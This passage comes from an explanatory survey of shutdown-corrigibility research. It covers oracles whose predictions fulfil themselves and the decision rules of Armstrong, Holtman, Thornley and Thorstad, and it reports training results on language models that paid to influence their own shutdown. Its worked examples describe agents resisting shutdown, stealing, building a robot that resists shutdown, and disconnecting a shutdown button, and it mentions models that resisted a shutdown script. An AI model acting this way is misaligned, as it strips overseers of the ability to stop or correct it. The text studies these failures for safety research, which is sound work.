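In all these designs, the designer accepts the gap between the two worlds for the sake of safety, but in a question-answering oracle the gap can be the purpose of the design. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may learn to make predictions that come true because people read them.

Suppose somebody asks an oracle whether a bank will survive the month. If nobody reads the answer, the bank will survive with probability 0.9. If people read a prediction of survival, that probability rises to 0.92. If they read a prediction of failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. An oracle that maximizes its chance of being right will therefore predict failure, because 0.95 is higher than 0.92.

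Holtman describes the remedy that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). It builds on Armstrong's earlier idea of occasionally erasing an answer, and rewards the oracle only for accurate answers that nobody reads. When nobody reads the prediction about the bank, the bank survives with a probability of 0.9, so the oracle predicts survival.

The oracle leaves the reading of its answer out of its calculation, just as the agent leaves out the button press. People read almost every answer, so the bound on the loss gives almost no protection, and the oracle's answers may be less accurate than they could be. In the bank example, its accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.92, but the bank usually survives. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse, people can read this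 and repair the bridge, which makes the prediction false but useful.

Holtman's version never hides an answer in the real world, but the people in the planning world always see a blank screen. The oracle's model must therefore predict how people respond to a blank screen, although the records it learns from contain no example of one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version supplies such examples by erasing answers at random. Holtman suggests that the model learn from earlier occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since that answer told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would.

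Neither version guarantees that the imagined world is free of predictions. If people who see a blank screen routinely consult a second oracle, the first oracle describes a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer. This makes the first oracle's answer harder for its users in the real world to interpret.

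## Other ways to state what a useful agent should maximize

An agent that plans as if its shutdown button will never be pressed makes bad bets because it gives a press the wrong probability. Letting the agent use the true probability usually gives it a reason to change that probability. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor's rule has the agent use the true probability but treat it as fixed while choosing. Thornley would train the agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares what people want may not need any such rule or training, because it will take a request to shut down as a reason to stop.

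### Using the true press probability but holding it fixed

Suppose that the agent follows a policy d, which may choose among actions at random. The policy leads to a press with some probability, P(press; d). To check whether another policy, d′, would be better, the agent gives it this score:

Score of d′ = P(no press; d) × E[U_N | do(no press); d′] + P(press; d) × E[U_S | do(press); d′]

The probabilities come from d and the outcomes from d′, so d′ cannot raise its score by making a press more or less likely. d satisfies the rule if no other policy scores higher than d.

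Sometimes only a random policy passes this test. In one game from the discussion of the rule, an opponent sees whether the agent has chosen 0 or 1 and copies it, and the agent earns 1 only if the two choices differ. The opponent's choice corresponds to the button. An agent that always chooses 0 treats the opponent's 0 as fixed, so it would rather choose 1. An agent that always chooses 1 would rather choose 0 for the same reason. Only choosing by a fair coin toss passes the test. The agent then calculates an expected payoff of 0.5 for each choice, although it earns nothing whichever it chooses.

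A stable policy always exists when the agent has finitely many actions. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also shows that games have Nash equilibria. It relies on three facts:

1. Any mixture of two policies is also a policy.
2. For every d, at least one policy has the highest score, and any mixture of highest-scoring policies also has the highest score.
3. If a sequence of policies approaches d, and their highest-scoring alternatives approach d′, then d′ has the highest score when the agent starts from d.

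The theorem then guarantees that some d is among its own highest-scoring alternatives. Finding it may take a great deal of computation.

### The ten-turn paperclip game

In the ten-turn game from the previous discussion of warning signs, people press the button after the eighth paperclip. The agent scores its paperclips if nobody presses and its turns spent shut down if somebody does. Suppose it plans to make n paperclips and then shut down for the remaining turns. If it sees a press after the eighth turn, it shuts down for the last two. With the press probability fixed at p, the plans score as follows:

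| Paperclips planned | Utility without a press | Utility with a press | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, from 0 to 8 | n | 10 − n | (1 − p) × n + p × (10 − n) |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 − 7p |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8p |

If p is below 5/9, planning ten paperclips scores highest, but following this plan makes a press certain. If p is above 5/9, planning none scores highest, but then nobody presses. At exactly 5/9, both plans score 50/9, or about 5.56, and every other plan scores less. The agent can produce this probability by planning ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and none with probability 4/9.

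An earlier attempt in the discussion set p to one half, where every plan for up to eight paperclips scores 5. That attempt did not account for the agent's ability to react to a press, which gives the plan for ten paperclips a score of 6.

The agent's score of 50/9 is five times its actual expected utility. When it plans ten paperclips, people always press after the eighth, which leaves it with a utility of 2. When it makes none, nobody presses and it gets 0. Its actual expected utility is 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, whereas stopping at seven paperclips would give it 7. At p = 5/9, the agent scores the seven-paperclip plan at only 43/9.

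The rule does much better when the agent cannot affect whether the button is pressed. At p = 0.5, the agent values the paperclip bet at −499,999.5 and declines it, if U_S counts the lost paperclips. It writes the stop routine for the construction machinery whenever the chance of a press is above 1 in 100,001. If the button is also unrelated to the work, every plan's score equals its actual expected utility.

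But an agent that can influence the press may bet badly even if it uses the "true" probability, because that probability is an average over its own random choices. In the courier problem, the country the courier visits will probably lose. Under the stable policy, the agent sends him to Northland and bets on Northland half the time, and sends him to Southland and bets on Southland the other half. Northland's overall chance is then 0.5, and the agent uses this figure even when it has sent the courier to Northland, which cuts Northland's chance to 0.1. The agent's expected utility is 0.1, although two of the four actions offer 0.8.

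### No preference about how long the agent runs

Thornley's theorems assume that the agent has complete preferences, and his remedy is to drop that assumption. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent trained this way can prefer three paperclips to two when the runs are equally long. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, however good or bad either is, so it chooses between them at random.

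Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would also decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never chooses between one definite length and another. Whatever it does, it gives every length some probability, so resisting shutdown only shifts probability between lengths. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never learn otherwise and would bet everything it had against that length.

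The argument then requires that a competent agent won't spend resources to make some outcomes more likely than others when it lacks a preference among them. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot doesn't care which of two identical cups it gets, and a barista hands them out at random. Bribing the barista to favor the right-hand cup would waste the user's money, so training would discourage it.

Together these conditions imply what Thornley calls neutrality. The agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good given every possible length and better given at least one. Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

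| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting costs it a paperclip at either length.

Neutrality does not settle choices in which one option is better for short runs and another for long ones. For example, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Given an early shutdown, earning now is better by $1, and given a late one, investing is better by $2. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, by adding transitivity and a weak form of the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The agent then adds up the expected utility of an option given each length,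 without multiplying by the probability of that length:

Score of an option = sum over lengths of u(option, given that length)

When dollars count equally at both lengths, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

### How likely shutdown is

A Neutrality+ agent behaves as if it could not affect when shutdown comes, not as if shutdown will never come. Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before those investments pay off. A designer who expects early shutdowns can train the agent to value a dollar earned in a short run more than a dollar earned in a long one, so that it acts as though short runs were more likely.

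However, these weights are part of the agent's preferences, so they don't change when the evidence does. Suppose the agent has equal weights and learns that the chance of an early shutdown is 99%. It still invests, for an actual expected gain of $0.03, instead of taking the $1. If the weight on an early shutdown were instead 70%, the agent would take the $1 even when the real chance of one was 1% and investing was worth $2.97 in expectation.

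This agent's bets have the same limits as those of an agent with fixed weights for the two states of the button. It declines the paperclip bet unless the designer gave early shutdown a weight below about one in a million. It still bets at the designer's odds, so anyone with better information about when people will shut it down can profit. The courier proof also applies, because neutrality requires the agent to prefer an option that does better in both cases.

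The loss can be much larger when the agent's behavior provokes the shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2. If people then leave it running, it earns another $100. They shut it down early 1% of the time if it works and 99% of the time if it steals. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. The user can expect about $3 if the agent steals and about $100 if it works.

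Thornley accepts this drawback but thinks it is limited, because people can shut down the stealing agent and retrain it. If they teach it to count stealing as a loss of $2, working becomes better at both lengths. This lets developers correct an agent's goals by trial and error, provided they make it neutral first and a later shutdown can still contain its mistakes.

Whether an agent prepares for shutdown depends on its preferences. If it prefers to avoid damage from machines that keep running after shutdown, it writes the stop routine, because it gives early shutdowns a positive weight. But neutrality rules out mending a loose wire in the shutdown button, because the repair leaves the agent somewhat worse off whenever shutdown comes and otherwise only makes an early shutdown more likely. Neutrality also doesn't prevent an agent from disabling the button by accident. Thornley imagines an agent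 that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only button because that is the best site, and recommends installing several buttons.

### Shutdown times as evidence

Neutrality+ still conditions on when shutdown happens, so the agent can manage the news. In Thornley's version of the coin problem, the agent has earned $2 by the time an early shutdown could come. After bad news, it will earn nothing more and run until the late shutdown. After good news, people will probably shut it down early, but if they don't, it will earn another $3. The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only after good news. This puts more good-news worlds among the long runs:

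| | No robot | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of bad news and a late shutdown | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of good news and an early shutdown | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability of good news and a late shutdown | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected dollars given an early shutdown | 2 | 2 |
| Expected dollars given a late shutdown | 2.5 | 3.33 |

The agent builds the robot if it costs little enough. Thornley expects few such cases in practice, because the agent has to commit before the news arrives. Once it hears the news, resisting would only cost it money at each length, so it would allow shutdown.

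Overseers can create a similar link without any commitment by the agent. In the earlier example, the risky project succeeds 60% of the time, and people stop it whenever it fails. Suppose there is also a tiny chance of an unrelated press, and the designer gives runs without a press a weight of 0.99. The risky project then scores about 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and the safe one scores 8, so the agent picks the risky project, even though its actual value is 6.

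Evidence about the agent's own power can also give it a reason to resist shutdown. In the paperclip example, suppose resisting successfully would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in a long run. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a token effort, which in his example raises its chance of avoiding an early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

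### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train simple agents to satisfy POST. Their main test world is a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four timesteps, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

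The training groups 64 runs into a series and pays the agent less for lengths it has already chosen often. In run i, a coin of value c earns:

Reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is 0.9, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length in this series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. If the agent has completed ten runs, eight of them long, the usual reward is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73, for a long run and by about 1.37 for a short one. The agent cannot tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

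Thornley and colleagues scored the trained agents in two ways. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which reaches 1 when it takes each of two lengths half the time. USEFULNESS is the measure described earlier, which compares the coins an agent collects with the best possible total for a run of the same length. They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one:

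| Training | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reward that discounts repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Both groups took about the same time to learn to collect coins. Thornley and colleagues conclude that making an agent shutdownable may have only a small downside. That conclusion leaves out the coins an agent misses in short runs, which USEFULNESS doesn't count. An agent that always takes the long run and its best coin collects 3, while one that splits its runs evenly between short and long collects 2.5 on average.

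In another grid, the value of one coin varied while the other stayed at 1. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so designers don't have to know exactly how much an agent could earn at each length. But these agents used a lookup table instead of a neural network, and the grids contained no chance events. The experiment shows that training can make agents choose lengths at random, but it does not test whether such agents refuse to give up reward to change the chance of shutdown.

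*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. Agents trained this way with the standard algorithms PPO and A2C scored 11% and 18% higher, respectively, on USEFULNESS in unfamiliar test grids than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues also gave two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choices in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Before training, Qwen's mean probability of paying was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to 0 for Llama.

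These are large changes for a setting that the training did not cover, but a neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown. A forum post on the work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for each of four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after training with a conventional reward. It was 17 to 27 points lower on a test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain.

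The loss of competence that Thorstad complains about has no upper limit, because a neutral agent would pass up the long run half the time even if the long run offered a coin worth 1,000. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, but who forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley considers a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. The owner should pay, because they would rather lose $10 than come back to a smashed windshield. A neutral agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but its users may well prefer the long run, and they bear the loss.

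### Treating a shutdown request as evidence

A designer could also give up on indifference and build an agent that has an incentive to stop when stopping is best for people. The agent would maximize the expected value of its actions for people, given all its information, including any request to shut down.

Thorstad develops this idea in reply to Thornley's proof that an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the outcome without one. Five of the proof's six assumptions are familiar principles of rational choice and planning. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of trying to manipulate the button, not about whether it has tried.

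Nobody in that model has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which people may do so. The agent can take such a request as a sign of danger. The request can also make the sixth assumption fail, because an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to resisting a request simply because people made it.

To illustrate how the evidence could work, suppose the agent thinks its project has a 95% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 5% chance of being harmful and worth −100. Shutting down is worth 0. The agent expects people to ask for a shutdown in 90% of the harmful cases and 5% of the good ones.

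| | Before hearing from people | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 5% | 0.6% | 49% |
| Expected value of continuing | 4.5 | 9.4 | −43.5 |

The agent works until people ask it to stop, and then it stops. Before it knows whether they will ask, it expects 8.5 units if the button they use to ask works and 4.5 if the button is broken. It would therefore give up to 4 units to repair a broken button. Neither utility indifference nor neutrality would lead it to do this.

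An agent that maximizes actual value also bets at the true odds, buys insurance when it is worth the price, and prepares for shutdown in proportion to how likely shutdown is and how harmful it would be if badly prepared for. The agent avoids the circle in the courier proof because it is not indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. Its safety therefore depends on what it values and how it interprets requests.

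The standard formal version of this approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework used in Carey's small games with the button state. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a similar assistance game, in which people send the agent both a shutdown instruction and their preferences about its other actions. The paper requires that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the agent's other actions not depend on each other. In the numerical example, by contrast, the agent takes a shutdown request as evidence that its project may be harmful.

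### What a mistaken agent learns from a request

Thornley and colleagues object that the approach requires an agent that already aims to maximize its user's utility function, which seems to require solving the whole alignment problem. Thorstad thinks much less would be enough, because an agent can often fail to do what people want and still care enough to stop when they warn it of a catastrophe. He limits his claim to warnings of catastrophe, and asks anyone who expects an agent to ignore them to explain why.

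An agent might resist shutdown because training leaves its behavior in unfamiliar situations undetermined. Thorstad discusses a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who consider every reward function that would have produced the right behavior in training. If one of these functions favors shutting down in a new situation, swapping its reward for being shut down with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent cares enough about the future, the second function favors staying on. If all such functions are equally likely and there are many states to swap, the agent will probably resist shutdown.

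Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one, and current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. In the DeepMind follow-up to the shutdown-script experiment, the three models also stopped resisting once researchers told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. This fits Thorstad's view that reasons matter, though the explanation may only have made the instruction clearer.

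An agent that understands a request perfectly may still draw the wrong conclusion if its goal is wrong, because the request corrects its beliefs about what will happen but not its values. Suppose the agent mistakenly values the harmful outcome at 20 instead of −100. The request still raises the agent's estimate of that outcome's probability from 5% to 49%. But the agent's expected value from continuing now rises from 10.5 to about 14.9, so the request makes it more inclined to continue.

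An agent with the right values can also ignore a shutdown request if it thinks people are poor judges. If it expects them to object to 30% of harmful projects and 20% of good ones, a request raises the probability of harm to only about 7%, and continuing is still worth about 2. The agent can also ignore a request if it trusts people but is too confident that its project is harmless. With a prior probability of harm of 0.1% and the original, more reliable overseers, continuing after a request is worth about 8.

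Such an agent also has a reason to disable the button. If it thinks that people are poor judges and that a press would force it to stop, it expects to lose 0.4 units by leaving the button working, so it would give up anything less than that to disconnect the button.
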